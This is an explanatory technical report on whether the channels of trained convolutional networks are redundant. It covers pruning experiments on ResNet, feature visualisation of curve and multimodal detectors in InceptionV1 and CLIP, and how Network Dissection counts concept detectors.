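# Channel redundancy in trained convolutional networks: whether channels learn different features, and what happens when most are dropped or averaged

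## What a channel is and what it means for one to be redundant

A convolutional neural network is a program, used mostly on images, that learns its internal numbers from examples. It passes an image through a stack of layers, and each layer turns its input into a set of two-dimensional maps, called channels or, in many papers, feature maps. Channel redundancy is, loosely, the degree to which a trained network could work without some of its channels. Engineers care about it because they want smaller and faster networks. People who study what networks learn also care, because a channel that duplicates another, or that no later layer uses, is unlikely to help explain what the network does.

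The evidence on whether channels are redundant seems to conflict. Feature visualisation, which involves making or finding images that strongly activate one chosen channel, suggests that many channels detect different things. Yet networks can still classify well after researchers delete hundreds of their channels. Part of this conflict is real, but much of it comes from the word "redundant", which has at least four meanings in this literature, and from seemingly minor experimental details that determine the result.

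### From input channels to output channels

A colour photograph enters the network as three channels (red, green and blue), and later layers have many more. For a layer that receives $c$ channels and produces $n$, *GhostNet* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the operation as $Y = X * f + b$, where $X$ is the stack of input channels, $f$ the weights, $b$ a constant for each output channel and $*$ the convolution. Each output channel has its own filter, a block of $c \times k \times k$ weights with one $k \times k$ slice for every input channel. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight in the filter by the input value beneath it and adds up the products across all the slices.

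For example, a filter with $k = 2$ might be applied to two input channels. At one position, the first channel's patch is (1, 2) over (0, 1), and the second's is (3, 0) over (1, 1). The filter's first slice is (1, 0) over (0, 1), and its second is (0, 1) over (−1, 0). The first slice contributes 1 + 1 = 2 and the second contributes −1, so with a constant of zero the output channel's value at that position is 1. Sliding the filter across the picture fills in the rest of the map. A layer with three such filters would produce three channels and have 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 weights.

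The weights of a convolutional layer with $c$ input channels, $n$ output channels and $k \times k$ kernels form an array of shape $n \times c \times k \times k$. Deleting an output channel removes one filter from that layer and one slice from every filter in the next layer, because the input to that slice no longer exists. Much of the commercial appeal of deleting channels comes from this saving in both layers.

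Two more steps usually follow the convolution. One is ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$. Before it comes batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to make training faster. It rescales each channel by that channel's own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

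Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift, one pair per channel, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of images. After training, the network uses fixed, stored values, so the step becomes one multiplication and one addition per channel.

The stored mean and variance describe the network as it was at the end of training. This causes trouble if someone later deletes channels upstream, because the incoming values change but the stored ones do not.

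### Residual blocks and the widths of ResNet-50

Most experiments on channel redundancy use residual networks, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* to make very deep networks trainable. A residual block computes a correction to its input and adds the input back: $y = F(x) + x$. The addition goes channel by channel, so channel 17 of the input is added to channel 17 of the correction, and a ReLU follows the sum. A chain of blocks maintains a running total, called the residual stream, that each block reads and adds to. Where the number of channels changes, a small extra convolution called a projection shortcut resizes the input before the addition.

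The 50-layer ResNet-50 has 16 blocks in four stages. Each block is a "bottleneck" of three convolutions: a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution that keeps the reduced number, and a 1×1 convolution that increases it again.

| Stage | Blocks | Map size | Channels inside the block | Channels in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 56×56 | 64 | 256 |
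| 2 | 4 | 28×28 | 128 | 512 |
| 3 | 6 | 14×14 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 3 | 7×7 | 512 | 2,048 |

A 3×3 convolution inside a first-stage block has 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 36,864 weights and performs about 116 million multiplications per image. After the last stage, the network averages each of the 2,048 maps to one number. These averages are the penultimate layer, and a linear classifier turns them into scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

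A channel inside a block feeds only the next convolution in that block, but every later block in the stage takes a residual stream channel as input and adds to it. Removing a stream channel properly therefore means cutting it out of all those blocks, so people who prune networks tend to leave the stream intact. *Structured Channel Network Pruning with Bi-Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2026), for instance, prunes ResNet-50 only inside its bottlenecks and keeps all the channels in the block outputs and projection shortcuts.

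### Four meanings of "redundant"

Shu (2026), in *Unified Response Geometry for Structured Pruning*, chose the same layers and deleted 30% of the channels from the first two convolutions of every ResNet-50 block, roughly 2,300 of 7,552 channels. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.6%, barely better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Shu then used a least-squares fit to adjust the next layer's weights so that the remaining channels compensated for the missing ones, which raised accuracy to 55.0%. Re-estimating the batch-normalisation means and variances raised it further to 64.1%. Intact versions of ResNet-50 score about 77% to 80%, depending on the training recipe and the test. Whether the deleted channels count as redundant therefore depends on whether the rest of the network may be adjusted after they are removed.

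The simplest kind of redundancy is one channel copying another. Han and colleagues displayed the maps that an early part of ResNet-50 produces for one image and marked three pairs that look alike. They then fitted a small filter to turn one map in each pair into the other. A 1×1 filter, which multiplies every value by the same number, left mean squared errors of only 0.004, 0.012 and 0.025, and a 7×7 filter did barely better. The maps in each pair are near copies up to scale, though the errors are hard to interpret without knowing how much the values in the maps vary. Because Han and colleagues chose pairs that already looked similar, the test shows that near copies exist in an early layer but not how common they are.

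A channel can also be a weighted sum of several others without resembling any of them. If a layer holds $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, no two of the three need look alike, yet any two determine the third. If the next layer gives them weights 2, 5 and 3, its output is $2a + 5b + 3(a + b) = 5a + 8b$, so one can delete the third channel and change the remaining weights to 5 and 8 without changing the output. An exact copy is the special case in which the sum has only one term. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) uses the word "redundant" only for this linear dependence. It counts the largest set of linearly independent channels in a layer and treats the rest as redundant, with some tolerance for small errors because real activations are never perfectly dependent. Redundancy in this sense is a property of the set of channels, so in the example one of the three is redundant, but any of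 them could be the one removed.

Many pruning papers use a different definition, in which a channel is redundant if deleting it barely changes the network's output. Casper and colleagues call such a channel "prunable"; this report uses "removable". A channel may be removable because it is almost always zero, because the weights applied to it are small, or because a later layer discards its contribution. It need not resemble another channel. Channels that are removable individually may not be removable together. If a hundred channels each supply 1% of an output, deleting any one of them has little effect, but deleting all of them removes the whole output. The reverse can happen when channels cancel. If two channels both equal $a$ and the next layer gives them weights of 5 and −5, deleting one shifts the output by $5a$, while deleting both leaves it unchanged.

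In the last sense, channels are redundant because information is spread across the whole layer. Imagine a hundred channels, each carrying the same signal plus its own random noise. No channel is an exact copy of another or an exact sum of others, but any fifty of them give nearly as good an estimate of the signal as all hundred. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found this sort of redundancy in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50. They kept a random 20% of the layer's 2,048 numbers and trained a linear classifier, known as a linear probe, to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The probe came within 5% of the accuracy of one trained on the full layer.

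However, how widely the information is spread depends on the task, so a claim that any large enough subset of a layer carries the information needs to specify which information. Nanda and colleagues could discard 90% of the layer and keep nine-tenths of the full accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they could discard only 20% for a dataset with 102 kinds of flower.

A new probe can learn to compensate for missing channels, so the test is fairly easy to pass. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) ran a stricter test in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*. They kept a random group of channels in the last hidden layer and set the others to zero, without retraining anything. In a wide residual network with 512 final channels, random groups of about 100 or more still classified nearly all of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly. The researchers call such groups "clones"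 and found that they differ only by a small amount of independent noise. Clones appeared only in wide networks that had fitted their training data completely and were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

### Copied and removable are different properties

A small example shows the difference between the first and third of these ideas. A layer has three channels with activations $a$, $a$ and $b$, where $b$ is unrelated to $a$. The next layer sums them with weights 1, 1 and 0, so its output is $2a$.

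The two copies of $a$ are redundant in the most literal sense, but setting one to zero reduces the output from $2a$ to $a$. Doubling the weight on the other copy restores the output exactly. Channel $b$ carries information found nowhere else in the layer, but deleting it changes nothing because its weight is zero. Someone looking only at activations would therefore remove a copy and keep $b$, while someone testing deletions one at a time would remove $b$ and keep both copies.

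Batch normalisation makes the damage worse than a halved output suggests. Suppose $a$ has mean 3 and standard deviation 1 over the training images, so the stored mean and standard deviation for the output $2a$ are 6 and 2. Take the learned scale as 1 and the shift as 0. An image with $a = 4$ originally gives (8 − 6)/2 = 1. With one copy removed, it gives (4 − 6)/2 = −1, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the channel no longer responds to that image. Re-estimating the stored values changes them to 3 and 1, which restores the result to (4 − 3)/1 = 1 without changing any weights. The recovery is complete here only because the output contains nothing besides $a$. In a real layer, other channels contribute to the same sum and their share of it changes, so re-estimating the stored values recovers only part of the loss.

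Casper and colleagues proved by construction that neither dependence nor removability of channels implies the other. They start from a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activations $u$ and output weights $\theta$, and build networks twice as wide that compute exactly the same function. Duplicating the layer and giving the second copy zero weight yields channels that are both dependent and removable. Replacing the second copy with unrelated activations $v$, still with zero weight, yields channels that are removable but not dependent. To get channels that are dependent but not removable, they keep both copies of $u$ and give them weights $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta + b)$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - b)$, where $b$ is now a large constant. With $\theta = 2$ and $b = 100$, the weights are 51 and −49. The output is still $2u$, but deleting the first copy leaves $-49u$ and deleting the second leaves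 $51u$. This network is artificial, but it shows that having a duplicate does not, in general, make a channel removable.

### What varies between experiments

Accuracy figures from different papers on channel redundancy look comparable and mostly are not. At least five choices stand behind each number.

The studies differ in which layer they tested. Shu worked inside the bottleneck blocks, while Nanda's and Doimo's groups worked at the end of the network, where deleting channels does less harm because the classifier reads them directly. If deleting half of them roughly halves every class score, the same class still scores highest. In the middle of the network, a halved signal goes through normalisation with stored values and ReLU thresholds, as in the example above, and the errors pass through every layer that follows.

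Removing a few more channels can sharply lower a network's score. In the run that ended at 64.1% with 30% of the inner channels removed, Shu also tried removing 40%, and the repaired network scored only 50.2%.

Pruning methods also differ in how they choose which channels to remove, and "random" can describe several of them. *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (Li, Adamczewski and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three uses of the word. Some researchers draw channels at random from the whole network. Others fix in advance how many channels each layer loses and draw at random within the layer. Li and colleagues randomise how many channels each layer loses, then use a score, such as the size of a filter's weights, to decide which ones. A good result from that last procedure is not evidence that a random set of channels would work.

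Experimenters also differ in what they do to the chosen channels. Setting a channel to zero just before the next convolution is equivalent to deleting it, but setting it to zero before batch normalisation is not, because the learned shift and stored mean turn the zero into another constant. Folding replaces each group of similar channels with its average, which keeps part of what the removed channels carried.

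The largest differences probably come from what happens afterwards. An experimenter may leave the damaged network as it is, recalibrate batch normalisation, refit the next layer's weights by least squares, train a new probe, or fine-tune the network by training all its remaining weights further. Li and colleagues found that the length of fine-tuning strongly influences the final accuracy, and that under a common procedure no scoring rule clearly beat the others. Shu did no fine-tuning and found large gaps between rules. At 30% deletion, keeping the filters with the largest weights gave 47.7% accuracy, while a rule that also avoids overlapping channels gave 65.4%. The two studies differ in other ways, but this suggests that long retraining hides a poor choice of channels. High accuracy after extensive fine-tuning is therefore evidence that a narrower network can learn the task from that starting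 point, which is a much weaker claim than that the deleted channels had nothing to contribute.

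## What individual channels respond to in InceptionV1 and in residual networks

Most of the evidence that channels differ from one another comes from feature visualisation, which produces pictures of what activates each channel. Feature visualisation papers often call a channel a "neuron" or a "unit", because a single filter produces the channel's whole map and each value in the map is the same detector applied at a different position. Below, "neuron" means a channel's value at one position.

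### How feature visualisation works

Training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise. They run it through the network and calculate, for every pixel, how much the chosen activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Then they move all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat. If $a(x)$ is the activation for image $x$ and $\eta$ is the step size, one round of this gradient ascent is

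$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x)$$

A 2×2 filter with weights (1, −1) in both rows has a response of 0 to a grey patch with every pixel at 0.5. The gradient for each pixel is the weight that multiplies it, so a step of 0.1 along the gradient changes the left pixels to 0.6 and the right ones to 0.4, and the response rises to 0.4. More steps add contrast until the patch becomes a vertical edge, which is what the filter detects. In deeper layers the gradient passes back through many filters and ReLUs, and nobody could guess the resulting picture from the weights.

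The quantity to maximise can be a single neuron, $\text{layer}_n[x,y,z]$, or a whole channel, $\text{layer}_n[:,:,z]$. The channel objective rewards the pattern at every position instead of just one, so the picture tends to fill with repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the channel objective for most of their images.

Without further constraints, the procedure mostly produces fine, noisy patterns that activate the channel strongly but do not occur in photographs. Researchers therefore add regularisers, which steer the search towards more natural images. Some penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step, though this also suppresses real edges. Others shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the channel after these changes build up. Researchers can also restrict the search to images that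 a separately trained generator can produce. The results look like photographs, but it is hard to tell what came from the channel and what came from the generator.

*Feature Visualization* relies mainly on small movements of the image. Each of its 2,560 optimisation steps pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. It also optimises the image as a sum of waves with decorrelated colours instead of pixel by pixel, which gives cleaner pictures in fewer steps.

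One picture can still mislead, because a channel may respond to several kinds of image and the search stops at one of them. The remedy in the paper is to make several pictures at once and reward them for differing. For each picture $a$, a matrix $G_a$ records which channels are active together, with entries

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} \text{layer}_n[x,y,i]\cdot\text{layer}_n[x,y,j]$$

and the search also maximises a diversity term $D$, which falls as these matrices become more alike:

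$$D = -\sum_{a\neq b} \cos(G_a, G_b)$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of two matrices, each treated as a list of numbers. It equals 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other.

For one channel, the ordinary picture showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. But some of the diverse pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the channel seemed to respond mostly to fur. The photographs that activated it broadly confirmed this, and they included one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

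The older and simpler method is to search a collection for the photographs that activate a channel most. It shows real images, and the search can also cover weak activations. But photographs contain many things at once. The photographs that most strongly activate one curve-detecting channel include many clocks, and someone who saw only those photographs might call it a clock detector. A picture optimised to activate the channel contains only what raised the activation, so most studies use both methods.

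### Curve detectors and other families in InceptionV1

The best-studied network is InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet that has no residual stream. Olah and collaborators spent several years studying its channels. As part of this work, they sorted 1,056 channels in the first five layers into families by hand. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a family as a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. To sort the channels, they looked at images optimised to activate each channel, the photographs that activated it most, and the weights connecting it to its neighbours. They studied a few channels for months and many for only a few minutes.

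The most thoroughly tested family consists of ten curve detectors in layer mixed3b. Each responds to curves in one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels, and responds less as the curve turns away from that orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose these detectors because they are only a few layers from the input and because artificial curves are easy to draw. When they rotated photographs that activated one detector, its response faded and the next detector's rose. Drawn curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average, and changes in colour and brightness made little difference.

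In the hardest test, Cammarata labelled more than 800 patches of ordinary images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated channel 379, one of the ten curve detectors. Strong activations came reliably from curves, but they were rare. The channel was active on only 11% of patches, usually weakly, and many of the patches that activated it weakly had not looked like curves to Cammarata. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the channel's total activation. Some of the rest came from subtle curves that the labelling had missed. So "curve detector" is a good name for this channel, though it describes the strong responses much better than the typical ones.

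The weights also provide evidence. *Zoom In* describes how each curve detector receives positive weights from earlier, cruder curve detectors of similar orientation, arranged along the path of the curve, and negative weights from those of opposite orientation. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that detectors with hand-set weights respond approximately as the trained channels do across a range of radii and orientations. Few other channels in any network have undergone such checks.

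The ten detectors leave gaps between their orientations, and other channels that each respond to two orientations help fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found more curve detectors in those gaps using sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a layer's activations in terms of a larger set of features. These extra detectors are not apparent in any single channel, so examining channels one at a time can understate what a layer represents.

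### Distinct detectors with a shared template

In many families, the channels differ only by a simple transformation. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes several kinds. Detectors for lines, edges and curves come in rotated copies. Circle detectors come in different sizes, usually in different layers. Some channels detect one hue surrounded by the opposite hue, and others in the same family do this for other hues. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirror images, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, become more common.

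These copies are not redundant in most of the senses introduced earlier. Rotating the vertical-edge filter from above, (1, −1) over (1, −1), by 90 degrees gives (1, 1) over (−1, −1). The response of this horizontal filter to a patch that perfectly matches the vertical one is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The two channels are active on different parts of the image, and no rescaling turns one map into the other. They do share a template, so someone who knows the first filter can write down the second just by rotating it 90 degrees.

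Linear dependence is a harder case. Adding the two filters gives (2, 0) over (0, −2), which detects a diagonal edge. A third family member with this filter would add no information before the ReLU, because its output would always equal the sum of the other two. The ReLU partly breaks the dependence. If the first two responses are 3 and −1, the third is 2, and after the ReLU the three values are 3, 0 and 2, so the third is no longer the sum of the first two. Determining how close real families come to such dependence requires measuring activations, because it can't be seen in pictures.

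Olah and colleagues tested the idea of a shared template by training a network in which half of the channels had to be rotated copies of learned filters, 16 per filter. It classified badly, which they attributed to a lack of tuning, but it learned counterparts of many InceptionV1 families, including curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parting fur. Sharing a template reduces the number of weights to learn but not the number of channels, because the network still computes all 16 maps and later layers can use the differences between them. InceptionV1, for example, builds its circle detectors by combining curve detectors with different orientations.

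Olah and colleagues note that some of the families have missing members and that individual channels may be wired slightly differently from others in their family. Finding the families took a lot of manual searching.

### Following one channel through ResNet-50

Some of these detectors also occur in residual networks. *Zoom In* shows curve detectors from InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a 50-layer residual network. It also shows high-low frequency detectors from the same four networks, which respond to a change from fine to coarse detail in a particular direction (*High-Low Frequency Detectors*, 2021). Olah and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, and it covers only a couple of low-level features.

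In residual networks, unlike in InceptionV1, blocks add to the stream channel by channel, so a channel after one block has a direct counterpart after the next. In *Visualizing Residual Networks*, a course project at the University of California, Berkeley, Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) followed the same channel index from block to block within a stage of a trained ResNet-50. For each channel, they collected the nine ImageNet validation images with the highest activation anywhere in the map. They also used guided backpropagation to trace activations back to the pixels responsible for them.

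The clearest case is channel 1660 in the last stage. Of the nine images that activate it most, one shows a tandem bicycle after the stage's first block, six do after the second, and all nine do after the third. The blocks' own contributions to the channel are more specific. The second block's contribution responds most to bicycles with two seats, and the third's responds to spokes. In an earlier stage, channel 400 at first responds to a single spot of light and later responds most to a spot with particular surroundings.

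Chu and colleagues picked those two channels because they were interesting. They also showed eight chosen at random, four from the first stage and four from the last, and the results were more mixed. In the first stage, channel 79 hardly changed, channel 150 went from slightly curved dark lines to loops and tight curves, and channel 210 had no recognisable subject until the second block, when it began to respond to parallel lines. In the last stage, channel 7 went from seven images of men in suits to nine. Chu and colleagues write that all four random last-stage channels were refined, but they describe channel 149, a mosaic detector, as showing little refinement.

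The correspondence breaks down between stages, where a projection changes the number of channels and channel 60 of one stage has no special relation to channel 60 of the next. Chu and colleagues took a preliminary look across one of these boundaries and found that a channel before it usually shared some of its top images with more than one channel after it. These counterparts then diverged in later blocks. If this is typical, channels overlap most at the start of a stage and become more distinct later in it, but the finding is only suggestive because Chu and colleagues gave no counts.

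### Keeping, overwriting or mixing a feature in ResNet-18

In *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2024) measured every channel in seven of the network's eight blocks instead of relying on hand-picked examples. ResNet-18 is smaller than ResNet-50, with two blocks in each of four stages and 64 to 512 channels in the residual stream. Longon left out the first block because its input comes from a pooling layer, where gradients are often zero and optimised images are hard to make.

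For a channel $c$ in a given block, call the value that arrives along the shortcut $I_c$, the block's own contribution $B_c$ and the output $O_c = \mathrm{ReLU}(I_c + B_c)$. Longon made one picture, here written $p_I$, that maximises the centre neuron of $I_c$, and another, $p_B$, that maximises the centre neuron of $B_c$. The mix ratio compares how strongly the output responds to each:

$$M_c = \frac{O_c(p_I)}{O_c(p_B)}$$

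A high ratio means the old feature skips through the block. A low ratio means the block's feature overwrites it, and a ratio near 1 means the output responds about equally to both. Longon capped the ratio at 5.

The mix ratio cannot distinguish a block that cancels most of the old feature from one that just adds a stronger signal of its own. Suppose the block's picture gives $I_c = 0$ and $B_c = 8$, so that the output is 8. If the input's picture gives $I_c = 6$ and $B_c = -4$, the block has cancelled most of the old feature, leaving an output of 2 and a ratio of 0.25. If the input's picture instead gives $I_c = 2$ and $B_c = 0$, the ratio is also 0.25, but the block has cancelled nothing.

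In a separate analysis of the mechanism, Longon found that in the blocks with a reasonable spread of ratios, channels with higher ratios had clearly smaller weights in the block's last convolution and batch normalisation. A feature therefore passes through largely because the block adds little to its channel. The evidence for active cancellation was inconsistent. As the input became more active, the block's contribution tended to fall more in overwritten channels than in skipped ones in block 3.1, but not in blocks 1.1 and 2.1.

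The ratios depend heavily on the type of block. The table gives Longon's pattern for each one and the number of scale-invariant channels Longon later counted. Block 2.0 is the first block of the second stage, and so on.

| Block | Type | Mix ratios | Scale-invariant channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | ordinary | spread out | 6 (9.4%) |
| 2.0 | starts a new stage | mostly overwrite | 2 (1.5%) |
| 2.1 | ordinary | spread out | 23 (18%) |
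| 3.0 | starts a new stage | mostly overwrite | 0 |
| 3.1 | ordinary | spread out | 46 (18%) |
| 4.0 | starts a new stage | mostly overwrite | 0 |
| 4.1 | ordinary | all between 0 and 0.25 | 0 |

The last block may not be replacing features wholesale, even though it appears to. Longon inspected the three channels there with ratios nearest to 1 and found that the input and block features had largely converged, which would make the input's version redundant. A block gets a low ratio whether it supplies a new feature or a much stronger version of one already in the stream. Channel 1660 in ResNet-50 shows that the same feature can get sharper from block to block.

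### Channels that respond to one pattern at two sizes

The mixed channels raise the question of what is being mixed. Longon suspected that many of them combine a small version of a pattern from the input with a large version from the block, so that the output responds to the pattern at either size. To pass as scale-invariant, a channel had to meet three conditions:

$$\tfrac{2}{3} < M_c < \tfrac{3}{2}$$

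$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(B_c(p_I)\big) < B_c\big(S(p_I)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_c(p_B)\big) < I_c\big(S^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $S$ enlarges a picture by cropping it to the middle and stretching that to full size, and $S^{-1}$ shrinks the picture and fills the border with reflections. The first condition requires the output to respond similarly to both features. The second requires that enlarging the input's picture makes it match the block better, and the third requires that shrinking the block's picture makes it match the input better.

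Many channels passed in blocks 1.1, 2.0, 2.1 and 3.1, but none did in 3.0, 4.0 or 4.1. In the last two blocks, each neuron's receptive field covers nearly the whole image, which leaves little room for a larger version of any feature. The paper shows the three highest-scoring channels from each block where any passed. Some are persuasive, such as oriented cylinders in two sizes, but Longon concedes that others are less so.

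Longon also admits that the conditions are certainly insufficient and probably let through false positives. The inequalities only require the response to rise by some amount, so a tiny accidental increase counts. Longon applied a stricter standard by repeating the test with each channel's top nine photographs in place of the optimised pictures. Twenty-three channels passed both versions: one in block 1.1, four in 2.0, and nine each in 2.1 and 3.1.

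Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, dropped the third condition and reported the counts in the table, 77 channels in all. At least as many channels should pass with fewer conditions, but in block 2.0 only two passed in 2025, whereas at least four had passed the stricter test in 2024 on the same network. Longon warns that results can vary because feature visualisation starts from random noise, and this discrepancy suggests that the variation matters, at least for blocks with few passing channels.

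The main addition in 2025 was a test of whether these channels help the network recognise objects at different sizes. Longon replaced all the passing channels in a block with their average values, enlarged the ImageNet validation images by cropping 10% to 50% of their width and height, and measured accuracy. For comparison, Longon repeated this ten times per block with equal numbers of channels drawn at random from those that had not passed. Longon used only random sets that lowered accuracy on unenlarged images at least as much as the scale-invariant set did, or nearly as much in block 3.1, where few sets met that standard. This rules out the explanation that the scale-invariant channels are more important in general.

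In both blocks tested, 2.1 and 3.1, removing the channels labelled scale-invariant disproportionately harmed performance on enlarged images. The effect was small but appeared at every degree of enlargement. This is modest evidence that the network uses the property the label describes, which pictures alone could not have provided. The result applies to these channels as a group, so some of them could still be mislabelled.

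### Channels in CLIP that respond to photographs, drawings and text

Some channels in CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions, respond to images that look quite different from one another. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) most closely studies a version of CLIP that processes images with an enlarged ResNet-50. Channel 244 in the last convolutional layer of this network responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of him and to an image of the word "spider". A face-detecting channel in InceptionV1, by contrast, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them or to text. Other CLIP channels respond to emotions, art styles, seasons, brands or parts of the world.

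The channels shown are a hand-organised selection, but Goh and colleagues also classified a sample of 50 from the layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and 6% made no sense to them. This is the closest any of these studies comes to an estimate for a whole layer, though it relies on the researchers' judgement and measures whether channels are understandable, not whether they differ.

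Several channels sometimes cover one broad subject. The network has three for Africa, and when Goh and colleagues coloured a map by each channel's response to country names, the channels appeared to respond most strongly to different regions. The team suspected further differences but felt it lacked the cultural knowledge to identify them, so channels that look like duplicates may differ in ways an observer cannot recognise.

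The East Africa channel, one of the three, also shows the danger of relying on top images. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images at different levels of activation and found that flags, country names and similar national symbols produced the channel's strongest responses. Its medium-strength responses, which were much more common, seemed to be mostly to people's ethnicity, and the nine or so most activating images would not have shown this.

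Some information has no channel of its own. OpenAI reported that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco channel. They believe the information is spread across the layer in some other form, much as Gorton's extra curve detectors are in InceptionV1.

### Why a gallery of different channels is not a count

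None of these studies was designed to measure how many channels in a layer are distinct, and the way the examples were chosen makes that number hard to infer. Cammarata's team chose a family that was easy to test. Longon measured nearly every channel but displayed those that scored highest on one property. Choosing varied examples can make a layer look diverse even if most of its channels are duplicates.

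A small random sample of channels can look varied even when many channels in the layer are redundant. Chu and colleagues drew four channels at random from the 2,048 in the last stage of ResNet-50, and the four were clearly different. But if the stage contained only 100 distinct features, with about 20 copies of each, four random channels would still all differ about 94% of the time.

Even examining 50 channels is not enough to rule out widespread duplication. If every channel in a layer of 2,560, the size of the one in CLIP, had exactly one identical copy, half the layer could be removed without losing information. Yet a random sample of 50 channels would contain no matching pair about 61% of the time.

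Counting distinct channels reliably requires comparing every channel with all the others. For 2,048 channels, that is about 2.1 million pairs, too many to compare by eye. It also requires a rule for when two channels count as the same. InceptionV1's ten curve detectors count as ten different channels if the rule compares their activations on the same images, but as copies of one channel if it ignores rotation.

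## Tests of whether each channel has its own meaning

One workable rule is to count two channels as the same if the same word from a fixed list fits both best. A computer can assign a word to every channel in a layer, and the number of different words is a rough count of what the layer detects. Nobody then has to compare two million pairs of pictures. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) devised a test of this kind in *Network Dissection*.

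### How Network Dissection labels a channel

The vocabulary comes from Broden, a collection of images that Bau and colleagues assembled from several existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, textures, materials and colours. Most labels mark the individual pixels that show the concept.

For each channel $k$, the procedure finds a threshold $T_k$ that the channel's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. It enlarges the channel's map to the size of the image and marks every pixel above the threshold, which gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$. It then compares the mask with $L_c(x)$, the pixels labelled with concept $c$, and divides their overlap by the area they cover together:

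$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

This "intersection over union" is 1 if the channel's strongest responses cover exactly the labelled pixels and 0 if they cover none of them. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the channel gets only the highest-scoring one.

A cut-off of 0.04 is lax in one way, because a channel can pass it even when most of its strongest responses lie outside the concept. Suppose the images contain 100,000 pixels, of which dogs cover 2,000 and a channel's mask covers 500. If 100 of those 500 pixels lie on dogs, the score is 100/(500 + 2,000 − 100), or about 0.042, and the channel counts as a dog detector. But the small mask also makes high scores hard to reach. If all 500 pixels lay on dogs, the score would still be only 0.25. Changing the cut-off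 changes the number of detectors, but Bau and colleagues found that it leaves the ranking of networks much the same.

Raters also checked the labels for AlexNet, an older and smaller classifier. Among channels that people could interpret, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels, compared with 82% of the human ones. The method is therefore much more trustworthy near the end of a network, where its vocabulary covers what the channels detect.

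### How many channels share a label

In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted the object detectors in the last convolutional layers of AlexNet and ResNet-152, a 152-layer residual network. One version of each network was trained on ImageNet and the other on Places, a collection of photographs labelled by type of scene.

| Network and training images | Channels in the layer | Object detectors | Different objects | Detectors per object |
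|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 | 2.3 |
| AlexNet, Places | 256 | 81 | 40 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 | 11.4 |
| ResNet-152, Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 | 9.2 |

ResNet-152 has eight times as many channels in this layer as AlexNet but detects only two to four times as many kinds of object. If channels with the same label were copies, one could keep 75 of the 858 detectors in the ImageNet version and discard the other 91%.

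A shared Broden label is poor evidence that two channels are redundant. In both networks trained on ImageNet, the most common label is "dog". Around 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a network needs many channels that respond differently to different dogs, but Broden has only one label for dogs. Broden also merges labels that differ only in position, such as "left" and "right" legs, so the mirror-image dog-snout detectors in InceptionV1 would count as repeats.

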